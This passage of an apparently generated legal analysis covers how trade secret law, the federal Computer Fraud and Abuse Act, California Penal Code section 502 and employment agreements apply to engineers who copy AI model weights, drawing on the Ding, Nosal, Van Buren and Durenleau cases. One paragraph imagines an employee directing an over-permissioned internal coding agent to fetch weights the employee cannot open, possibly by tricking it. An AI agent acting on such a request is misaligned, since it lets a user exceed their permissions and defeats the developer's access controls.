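The defense also challenged the evidence of intent. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that his client had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. He said prosecutors were asking jurors to speculate about what Ding would have done.

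The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the conviction stood for less than seven months.

### Why the dates decided the case

A person commits economic espionage only if they have the required state of mind when they commit the prohibited act. Every count against Ding covered a period that ended on 17 April 2023, although the indictment alleged a last upload on 2 May. But the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023. Prosecutors had proved the copying but, at best, only a later intent to benefit the state.

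Prosecutors first tried to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Judge Chhabria called this a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

The second was to rely on Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023. By then he was dealing with state bodies, so the act and the intent might have coincided. Chhabria doubted that the download was a theft, because each upload had taken new information from Google, but the download only moved what Ding had already stolen "to a different medium", as Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* quotes him. He also said that prosecutors had never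 presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets, and that they could not change their case after the verdict.

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions and postponed his decision on the espionage counts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had made the uploads to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The evidence of a commercial motive came from the same months as the uploads, so the timing problem did not affect the theft counts.

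On 20 August the judge granted a judgment of acquittal on the seven espionage counts, ruling that the evidence could not support a guilty verdict even when viewed in the way most favorable to the prosecution. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

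The ruling is easier to defend for the first uploads than for the last. In May 2022 Ding was looking for a job. By early 2023 he was setting up a company in China to sell software for AI supercomputers, and public universities and government agencies were obvious potential customers. A jury might think he must have known this. But prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew the theft would benefit the state, which requires much more than foreseeing that a state body might one day buy his product.

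Ding's disorganization may also have helped him. Chhabria called Ding's efforts ["ad hoc, disorganized and feeble"], according to Law360. Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof of intent. A more capable thief might have signed contracts with state customers before copying anything, and prosecutors could have shown those contracts to the jury.

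Prosecutors might have avoided the timing problem by charging Ding with possession through December 2023, when he still had the files. Section 1831 also covers a person who possesses a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. The indictment included that offense, but with the same April end date as the other charges. A later end date would have let the jury consider his intent during the autumn, although prosecutors would still have had to show that he wanted to do more than sell services to the state.

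This approach had worked against Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer in California. Chinese officials had sent him lists of technical questions in the 1980s, and in 2006 the FBI found a huge collection of company documents at his home. A judge convicted him of economic espionage for possessing some of them, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2011. Chung's long history of helping China supported an inference about why he still had the documents. In Ding's case, prosecutors had to use what he did in the autumn to show what he had intended months before.

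### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeal

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution on the remaining theft counts. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that he had intended to cause any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They also cited Chhabria's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed incapable of getting his startup going.

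On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Confirming the figure would require the court's written judgment, but both amounts are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

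Federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year, so Ding would have been eligible with a sentence of a year and a day. But a sentence under a year can help a noncitizen such as Ding in immigration proceedings, because immigration law generally counts a theft as an "aggravated felony" only if the sentence is at least a year.

On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus: its management company, two of its investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owned. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and targets foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their equity or debt, according to China Money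 Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The government could impose the sanctions on companies that no prosecutor had charged, without proving anything to a jury. The acquittal did not prevent this, since the sanctions law does not require that a theft benefit a foreign state. But the measures mostly hurt companies that want American money, and might have little effect on a foreign buyer with ample funding at home.

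MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal like his, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Their appeal would not put him on trial twice for the same crime, because a higher court that disagreed with Chhabria could restore the jury's verdict.

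### Other cases that turned on a foreign state

Hanjuan Jin's case ended much as Ding's did. Jin was a software engineer at Motorola in Illinois. In February 2007 customs officers stopped her at Chicago's O'Hare airport with a one-way ticket to Beijing, about $30,000 in cash and more than 1,000 Motorola documents. She had also been working for a Chinese company that developed telecommunications equipment for China's military.

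In 2012 a judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Jin of three counts of theft of trade secrets but acquitted her of three counts of economic espionage. The evidence linked her Chinese employer to the military, but it did not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she intended or knew that taking Motorola's secrets would benefit the Chinese government. Even without an espionage conviction, she received four years in prison, about four times Ding's sentence.

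Prosecutors had more success against Walter Liew, an engineer in California who sold DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. The contracts were worth about $28 million. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received a 15-year prison sentence. Unlike Ding, Liew had contracts with state-owned buyers and supplied the technology to them, which showed whom he meant to benefit.

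Prosecutors had far less success against the buyers. In 2012 they charged Pangang and three subsidiaries under the Economic Espionage Act, the first time they had charged a company owned by the Chinese government under that law. For years the companies argued that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summonses, and judges repeatedly agreed. The companies then claimed immunity as arms of the Chinese state. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021 and a different version of it in 2025.

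The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department permanently dropped the case without giving a reason. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving conduct that was decades old and spread across borders. State ownership had made the link with a government easier to show, but it had also let the defendants argue for years about whether an American court could try them.

After a trial without a jury, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted the state-owned Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and conspiracy, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. Her short written order did not explain why. Even when a defendant belongs to a foreign state, prosecutors must also prove that it knowingly took part in the theft.

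### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors have so far avoided these difficulties in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026. They charged him under wiretapping law with an offense that carries up to five years in prison. To convict him, they do not have to prove that anyone discussed a trade secret in the room, or that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

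Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder, whose contents were encrypted, in a room he had no authority to use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, meetings there often covered OpenAI's dealings with governments. OpenAI has said it has evidence that he planned to place more devices elsewhere in the office.

In later filings, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had ties to the Saudi state. They said he was in frequent contact with a member of the royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also said a Saudi military official had paid for the one-way tickets on which Alfozan's wife and son left the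 country the day after his arrest. They asked a judge to keep him in custody until trial, noting that Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States.

His lawyers said he had bought one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, so that they could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November, and had always planned to return. One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

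The allegations, even if true, might not support a charge under section 1831. As of 19 October, prosecutors had not said what Alfozan wanted to do with the recordings. A royal relative is a foreign agent only if they represent the government, and the AI venture is a foreign instrumentality only if the state substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Prosecutors would also have to show that Alfozan was trying to capture trade secrets, and that he intended or knew that this would benefit such an agent or instrumentality. A message asking for particular information, sent before he installed the device, would be far stronger evidence than a job offer or a plane ticket.

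## What computer fraud law says about employees who already have access

Linwei Ding copied confidential documents from Google for about a year, but prosecutors never charged him with computer fraud, probably because his job gave him permission to open the documents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people for entering computers, or parts of computers, that are closed to them. If a developer lets an engineer open its model weights, the engineer may be able to steal them without breaking this law.

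### The two phrases

The CFAA offense that matters most for insiders is 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, so practically every machine with an internet connection qualifies.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone meant to profit, so Engineer A could not defend against this charge by claiming that the copied weights were only a souvenir. According to a Senate report on the 1986 act, even looking at data counts as obtaining it. The case against an insider therefore often depends on whether the access was authorized.

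The act does not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply the phrase to people who have no permission to use the computer, such as outside hackers. Under the act's definition, a person who does have permission "exceeds authorized access" if they use that access to get or change information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

Most cases against insiders therefore depend on the second phrase. For years, courts disagreed about employees who were allowed to open files but did so for a purpose their employer had forbidden. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* observes that in these cases an employment policy, rather than a barrier such as a password, often determined whether the employee had committed a crime.

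The Seventh Circuit took an especially broad view of unauthorized access in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). An employee who had decided to start his own business erased the files on his work laptop before returning it. The court held that his disloyalty had already ended his authority to use the laptop. By that reasoning, Engineer A would lose all authorization as soon as A decided to take the weights to a rival, even if A's password still worked.

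### The two Nosal cases

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, disagreed. David Nosal worked for Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm with a confidential database of more than a million potential candidates. In 2004 he announced that he was leaving, and secretly began to set up a competitor. Colleagues who still worked at Korn/Ferry used their own logins to download data for the new business, although company policy forbade it. Prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access.

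In *Nosal I* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected these charges nine to two. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski held that the phrase covers breaches of "restrictions on access to information, and not restrictions on its use", according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Nosal* (2012). The government had argued that "so" in the definition means "in that manner", and that the definition therefore covers an employer's limits on use. Kozinski replied in the Ninth Circuit's opinion, *United States v. Nosal*, that this reading would turn "an anti-hacking statute into an expansive misappropriation statute".

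Kozinski did give two examples of how an employee with permission to see information might still break the law, and an AI developer's engineers could do either. In the first, an employee who is allowed to view a database but not download it gets around the security measures and copies it to a thumb drive. In the second, an employee who is allowed to use the database only through his own login borrows a colleague's to hide what he is doing.

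Nosal still faced other charges. After his partners left Korn/Ferry and the company canceled their logins, the partners used the username and password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there, to go back into the database at least three times. A jury convicted Nosal as an accomplice to this access, and of trade secret theft and conspiracy.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *Nosal II* (2016). Judge Margaret McKeown reasoned that only a computer's owner can authorize people to use it, so the assistant could not readmit people the company had shut out. The court wrote that clearly revoking someone's access closes "both the front door and the back door". It also held that a person can violate the act without defeating a technological barrier.

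Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he feared the ruling could make criminals of ordinary people who share passwords. If only the computer owner's permission counts, someone who logs in to a spouse's Facebook account with the spouse's consent might be committing a crime, since Facebook prohibits it. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), proposed a compromise that would let people rely on an account holder's permission unless the computer's owner had banned them. Under that rule, the spouse would be protected but Nosal would still be guilty.

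### Van Buren v. United States

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who accepted money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. The request was part of an FBI sting. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA.

In June 2021 the Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read the word "so" more narrowly than the government did. She took it to refer to the method the definition has just described, which is using a computer that one has permission to access. Van Buren was entitled to get license plate records that way, so his reason for getting them did not matter.

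Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a file, folder or database. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) repeats the case's example of a worker who may open Folder Y but not Folder X. The worker does not break the law by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but might by taking information from Folder X. Barrett also pointed out that many employers allow their computers to be used only for business, so on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer would be committing a federal crime.

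Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that whether someone is entitled to do something depends on the circumstances. A person with permission to enter land for one purpose can trespass by entering it for another, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently. His view fits ordinary intuitions about Engineer A, since the developer gave A access to the weights to improve the model, not to take them to a rival.

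The majority's rule leaves that conduct to other laws. A month after the decision, the Congressional Research Service explained that an employee with permission to obtain business records for billing does not violate the CFAA by obtaining them to sell to a competitor or a foreign government.

### Whether a written rule can close a gate

Suppose every engineer's account can open a folder of unreleased weights, but the staff handbook forbids anyone outside the model team to open it. This rule restricts who may open the folder, whatever their purpose. In footnote 8 of Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether such a rule can put the folder off limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether only a technical barrier can.

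The Congressional Research Service thinks an employee who plays solitaire at work might, in theory, break the law if a policy bans everyone from opening the computer's games folder. But it also notes that much of the opinion describes the CFAA as a law against hacking, which is hard to reconcile with punishing someone for opening an unlocked folder.

In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), the law professor Orin Kerr would ask whether the person got past a requirement to prove their identity, such as a password prompt. The Court's next footnote gives this view some support, because it links authorization to whether a user's credentials let them in. Kerr accepts that courts still have to separate real barriers from "speed bumps", and that shared expectations about privacy will affect how they do so.

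A developer probably cannot solve the problem by rewording its handbook, because a rule such as "Do not open the weights for personal reasons" is still about purpose. In *Van Buren*, the government argued that a ban on using the database for private purposes was a limit on access, unlike a ban on using the information in it. The Court rejected the distinction, as the digital rights group EFF points out.

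Under a charging policy the Justice Department adopted in 2022, prosecutors may bring an "exceeds authorized access" case only if computer code or configuration, not just a contract or employee policy, separates the forbidden area from the rest. The defendant must also have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. The department can change this policy, and the policy does not bind companies that sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

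### What appeals courts have done since

The Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court thought that the ban on accessing a computer "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to a website open to everyone. That reasoning is of little help to employees who take AI models, since AI developers keep their weights behind logins.

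The Third Circuit's decision in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025) is much closer to an insider case. Nicole Durenleau was a compliance manager at a debt collection company in Pennsylvania. In January 2021 she was at home with COVID and urgently needed a password to renew a state license, but had no company laptop and could not connect to the company's network. She gave her login to Jamie Badaczewski, a friend in marketing. Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau from the office, opened a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords and sent her the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal Gmail account, apparently by accident.

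Company policy forbade employees to share passwords. After Durenleau resigned, complaining of sexual harassment, the company sued both women under the CFAA. It argued that its firewalls and remote-access controls had blocked Durenleau's access while she was at home, so she had none to share.

In *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau* (2025), the Third Circuit ruled for the employees. Judge Ambro's opinion held that, without evidence of "code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking its computer-use policies. It suggested that employers sue for breach of contract, fraud or negligence instead. Within the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, the ruling largely answers the question that *Van Buren* left open.

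The court issued an amended opinion in October 2025, which NRA Group attached to its *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). The new version includes more discussion of intent. The judges would have ruled for Badaczewski even if she had exceeded her access, because she had testified that she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted.

NRA Group told the Supreme Court that the ruling left employers with no remedy under the CFAA even when they backed their policies with technical controls. It had a point about Badaczewski, who opened files that her own account apparently did not let her see, but the facts made the case against her unappealing. Justice Alito refused to put the ruling on hold in January 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25A841* (2026). On 30 March the full Court declined to hear the case, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies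 Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). The Third Circuit's decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it, and courts outside that circuit remain free to disagree.

### Four versions of Engineer A

Suppose Engineer A works on the model every day and has normal read access to the weights. A copies them to a personal cloud account and leaves for a rival. Under *Van Buren*, this is almost certainly not a CFAA violation, because A was allowed to access the weights and A's motive is irrelevant.

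The answer is less clear if A's account can load the weights into a running model but the server blocks downloads, and A writes a program to get around the block. Kozinski's thumb drive example suggests that A has exceeded authorized access. A's lawyer would reply that under *Van Buren* it matters only whether A could get the information by computer, and that A could already do so by loading the model. The developer would have a better argument if loading the model never exposed the weights themselves to A, because A would then have taken information that the account never made available.

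Suppose the weights are in a restricted folder that A's account cannot open. A gets in through a misconfigured server, or uses an administrator's tool to give A's own account permission. A is then the "inside hacker" whom the second phrase was written to catch, and is probably guilty even if A copies nothing. If the folder has only a warning label, the case depends on whether a written rule counts as a limit on access. An engineer who reaches the folder by clicking a wrong link has not entered it intentionally.

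In the third version, A uses a colleague's login. If A cannot open the weights and steals the colleague's password to reach them, A has bypassed an access control much as an outside hacker would. If the colleague lent the password, A would cite *Durenleau*, where the court treated a borrowed login as giving a current employee access. The developer would cite *Nosal II*, which requires permission from the company. But *Nosal II* concerned people whose access the company had revoked, so it does not settle the question for current employees. A's purpose would still hurt the defense, because Badaczewski, the employee in *Durenleau*, thought she was helping with urgent work, and A could hardly claim the same.

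Engineer A might instead log in after resigning. In *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that people act without authorization if they use an employer's computer after the employer has withdrawn permission. This is the clearest of the four cases if the developer has closed A's account and A finds another way in. If the developer forgot to close it and A's old password still works, A could argue that the system still allowed access. That argument is weak if the developer has told A in writing that access has ended. The Third Circuit limited its holding to current employees and distinguished an earlier case in which a contractor logged on after being fired and told to stay away. But resigning does not by itself end access. An engineer who copies weights during a notice period, while the company still permits use of its systems, is in the same position as the first version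 of A.

### The $5,000 loss and why copying may not meet it

To bring a civil suit under the CFAA, a developer must also have suffered "damage or loss", and in most business cases the loss must come to at least $5,000 within a year. This can be a problem even though training a model costs far more, because the act uses both words in a narrow sense that is very different from the "loss" judges consider when they sentence a thief.

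Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying weights causes neither kind of harm, since the original file stays intact and the model keeps running. Loss means reasonable costs such as responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring data. It includes lost revenue only if the revenue was lost "because of interruption of service". If a rival used stolen weights to take $60 million in profits from the developer, as in the earlier example of the $500 million model, those profits would not count as loss because the developer's service was never interrupted.

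The developer's best hope of showing loss is the cost of its investigation. If it pays a forensics firm $40,000 to find out what A copied and how, it can argue that this was a cost of responding to the offense. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit counted the hours that Facebook's employees spent investigating and blocking an intruder. But in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court said that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and are a poor fit for the misuse of information. Defendants now cite that passage to argue that an investigation into copying does not count unless the intrusion also threatened the system.

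The $5,000 threshold doesn't apply in a few situations, including when the violation caused a threat to public health or safety. A developer might try to use this exception if A had taken a model that could help people make biological weapons. The developer would still have to show some damage or loss, and persuade a court that the threat came from the intrusion rather than from what somebody might later do with the weights.

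Even a successful civil claim may not be worth much. The developer could recover its economic losses and get an injunction, but the CFAA, unlike the Defend Trade Secrets Act, does not let it claim the rival's profits. The developer also has only two years to sue under the CFAA, compared with three under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A federal prosecutor does not have to prove any loss to convict someone under section 1030(a)(2).

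### California Penal Code section 502

California's computer crime law covers much of what *Van Buren* excluded. Section 502(c)(2) of the state's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and "without permission" take, copy or use data from it. A person who was allowed to log in can still break this law by copying data without permission.

The Ninth Circuit explained the difference between the CFAA and California's computer crime law in *United States v. Christensen* (2015). A Los Angeles police officer had searched police databases for a private investigator, much as Van Buren later searched one in Georgia. The court threw out the officer's CFAA convictions because of *Nosal I*. But it held that the California law covers someone who logs in with a valid password and then improperly takes, copies or uses the information.

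California's courts have final authority over what a California statute means, and their decisions are somewhat mixed. In *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a state appeals court held that an officer who looked up celebrities on police computers had not violated a different part of section 502, the one that forbids access without permission. But in *People v. Childs* (2013), another state appeals court upheld the conviction of a network engineer who had locked San Francisco out of its own network, and rejected his argument that the law was meant for outside hackers.

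All four versions of Engineer A probably violated section 502(c)(2) if A knew that the developer did not allow personal copies. The law exempts acts within the scope of a person's employment, but only if they are reasonably necessary to the person's work, and nobody's assignment requires uploading weights to a personal account. Unlike trade secret law, section 502 does not require the data to be secret, but it would not cover Researcher B, who remembered a training method and copied no data.

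A serious violation can bring up to three years in state prison, less than the ten-year maximum for federal trade secret theft. State prosecutors bring these cases, so a presidential pardon like Levandowski's would not cover a conviction. The developer can also sue, with no $5,000 minimum, and can recover the cost of checking whether the intruder altered its systems. A court can also award legal fees, and punitive damages if the employee acted with malice or fraud.

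### How access settings decide whether the federal law applies

A written ban on personal copies can make copying unlawful under section 502, but the same ban may have no effect under the CFAA. Whether the CFAA applies usually depends on the access settings on the developer's servers. An engineer who opens a weights file on a server that all research staff can access probably hasn't violated the CFAA. Opening the file could be a federal crime, though, if the developer had given access only to the 30 people who needed it and the engineer wasn't one of them.

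Sidley's *3rd Circ Ruling Forces a Shift in Employer CFAA Probes* (2025) advises employers that, after *Durenleau*, misuse of permitted access no longer supports a CFAA claim unless the employee breached a technical barrier such as a firewall. For an AI developer, that means storing weights separately from ordinary research files, granting access to named people, removing it when they change teams and closing their accounts on the day they leave. These controls also count as reasonable measures to protect a trade secret.

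AI agents make it harder to decide what an employee was authorized to access. Suppose a developer gives an internal coding agent broader permissions than most engineers have, and A asks the agent to fetch weights that A's own account cannot open. A could argue that the developer left the weights open to A by letting A direct the agent. The developer would have a stronger case if the agent checked each request against the permissions of the person making it, because A would then have had to trick the agent or break its controls.

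Some employees have to work with the weights, however carefully a developer sets these permissions. They know the model best and can copy it most easily, and their permission to open the file gives them a defense under the CFAA. To hold them to account, the developer has to rely on trade secret law, state laws such as section 502, and whatever the employees promised when they took the job.

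## What employment agreements add: ownership, secrecy and limits on leaving

An engineer with permission to open the weights may escape the CFAA, but has almost certainly signed an employment agreement. Part of xAI's is public, because xAI quoted it when it sued Xuechen Li, the engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), every employee has to sign an Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement, and Li signed his on 26 February 2024, the day he started. Its title names two of four kinds of promise that people often confuse:

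| Clause | What the employee promises | What it means for Researcher B, who remembers an unpublished method | In California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention assignment | To transfer to the employer the rights in what the employee creates at work | The old employer owns the method, even if B invented it | Enforceable within limits |
| Confidentiality | Not to disclose or use the employer's information | B may not explain the method to a new employer | Enforceable, unless it is so broad that B could not work in the field |
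| Non-compete | Not to work for a rival for a time after leaving | B may not take the job | Void |
| Non-solicitation | Not to recruit colleagues or approach customers | B may not bring the rest of the team | Mostly void once the employee has left |

Breaking a promise not to recruit colleagues can be expensive, as when arbitrators awarded Google $179 million against Levandowski. An employee who recruits for a future rival while still on the payroll also breaches a duty of loyalty, which California enforces. In California, a promise not to recruit is much weaker after the employee leaves. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), a state appeals court refused to enforce a ban on recruiting former colleagues, although the employees in that case were professional recruiters, so the ban kept them from their ordinary work.

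### Who owns an invention

A company does not own an invention just because it employs the inventor. In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior Univ. v. Roche Molecular* (2011), which arose from two contracts signed by the same inventor, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the rights belong to the inventor unless the inventor transfers them.

In 1988 Mark Holodniy joined a Stanford laboratory and signed a form with the words "I agree to assign" his inventions to the university. Stanford then sent him to Cetus, a company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. To get in, he signed a visitor's agreement that said "I will assign and do hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of his access. Over nine months there he worked out a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford patented the method, Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus, and in 2005 Stanford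 sued Roche for infringement.

Stanford lost, even though Holodniy had signed its agreement before he signed Cetus's. Judge Richard Linn of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, held in 2009 that "agree to assign" in Stanford's agreement was only a promise to transfer rights later. Cetus's agreement said "do hereby assign", which transferred them in advance. Cetus therefore had a claim to the invention as soon as it existed, and that claim became full legal title when Stanford applied for the patent in 1992. Holodniy signed his rights over to Stanford in 1995, but he had none left to give. Roche was a part-owner through Cetus, so Stanford could not sue it for infringement.

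The Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two, but it decided only whether a federal law on government-funded research had automatically given Stanford the rights. It did not review the lower court's reading of the two clauses, as noted by the law firm Taft, which advises employers to write "hereby assigns". Three justices left room to reconsider that reading later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds the Bayh-Dole Act Only Lets Employers Keep What* (2011).

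AI developers patent few of their training methods, but ownership also matters for trade secrets, because only a secret's owner can sue under the DTSA. Without an assignment, Researcher B could claim to own a method that B devised. That claim would usually fail for an ordinary employee, because courts tend to give the employer whatever it hired someone to create, and copyright law treats the employer as the author of code that employees write on the job.

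The wording matters more for contractors, visiting academics and people with two employers. Suppose a professor spends two days a week at an AI developer and invents a better way to filter training data. If the university's contract says "hereby assigns" and the developer's says "agrees to assign", the university may have the better claim to any patent. If the university then applied for one, the developer would lose its secret when the application became public.

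### Inventions made at home or after leaving

Section 2870 of California's Labor Code bars an employer from using an assignment clause to claim an invention that the employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The employer can still claim the invention if it resulted from the employee's work for the company, or if it related to the company's business or to its "actual or demonstrably anticipated" research. If a clause claims more than this, the excess is unenforceable, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

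The second exception is narrow for most employees, but a company that builds general-purpose AI can argue that nearly any software relates to its business. An engineer there who designs a bicycle lock at home on Sundays owns it, but might not own a small model trained in the same hours to identify birds, even if the work used only a personal laptop and public data. The company would argue that the model relates to its business because it trains models that recognize images, and the engineer would answer that it has no plans to sell anything for birdwatchers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2872* requires the employee to prove that the protection applies, and requires the employer to give written notice of it when the employee signs the agreement.

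Some employers have tried to claim inventions that employees made after leaving. Richard Alleshouse was an engineer at Wave Loch, a California company that designed artificial surfing rides for water parks. His last day was 3 August 2012. The next day he began a notebook of ideas for a new company, and in October he and his business partner, Yong Yeh, filed the first of their patent applications. Alleshouse's contract gave Wave Loch any invention "suggested by" his work there or "in any way connected" to its existing or contemplated business, with no time limit. Wave Loch's successor demanded the patents, and a trial judge ruled in its favor.

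The Federal Circuit reversed in *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020). Both sides accepted that Alleshouse had come up with the inventions after leaving and had used no confidential information. Judge Richard Taranto reasoned that anybody in Alleshouse's position would have learned a great deal about the business and would have the best job prospects in the same field. If his old employer owned whatever he invented in that field for the rest of his life, few competitors would have reason to hire him. The court therefore held the clause void under the California law that bans non-competes. A federal judge in California had struck down a clause that lasted only one year as early as 1972.

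Wave Loch's successor mainly argued that section 2870 approved clauses like this one. The court replied that the section does not clearly cover inventions made after a job ends, so it could not make the clause valid. The company also worried that a dishonest employee could withhold good ideas from an employer. In a footnote, the court suggested that employers might address this in other ways, such as requiring staff to disclose their inventions. The worry has some force in AI research, where an idea may take only a few lines to write down and a researcher can plausibly claim to have thought of it the week after leaving. No California state court had ruled on the point, so the decision is a federal court's prediction of how those courts would rule.

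### What a confidentiality clause protects

xAI's agreement defines confidential information as "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to the company. The definition lists trade secrets, source code, know-how and techniques, and ends with any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. That covers a good deal that might not qualify as a trade secret, such as the date of a product launch, the name of a project the company has just canceled, or a training setting so close to a published one that a court would call it readily ascertainable.

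To win on breach of contract, an employer also does not have to prove that the information draws economic value from secrecy or that the employee used improper means. Breach generally does not depend on what the employee intended, so Engineer A could break the agreement by keeping the weights as a souvenir or in a forgotten backup.

Some of the most useful terms apply when an employee leaves. xAI's agreement requires a departing employee to return every document and device, give the company a copy of any confidential information on personal systems, permanently delete it from those systems and let xAI check. If xAI asks, the employee must also sign a certificate confirming all this. These promises let a developer act on copying before it has evidence that a rival has received anything. They also help with a trade secret claim. Beck Reed Riden reports that xAI attached several such agreements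 to its amended complaint against OpenAI to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

These promises protect a company less if the employee lies. According to xAI, Li copied its files on 25 July 2025, resigned on 28 July and on 1 August signed the certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI says it let him leave without further investigation because it relied on that certificate. It found the upload on 11 August in a routine review of security logs. According to xAI, Li then admitted in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he signed another contract, giving xAI access to his devices and accounts, but xAI says he left out the password to the most important account. xAI sued on 28 August.

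Breach of contract was the first claim in the complaint, ahead of trade secret theft. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) used the agreement's definition of confidential information and forbade Li to violate any of the agreement's terms. Li had to give up his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and list every place where he had stored xAI's information. The temporary ban on working at OpenAI also covered doing generative AI work at any other competitor and discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff. If handing over devices or answering questions might incriminate Li, he could object under the Fifth Amendment before the judge decided whether he had to comply. An employee's promise to give an employer access to a laptop does not necessarily settle whether he must comply with such an order.

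### When secrecy amounts to a non-compete

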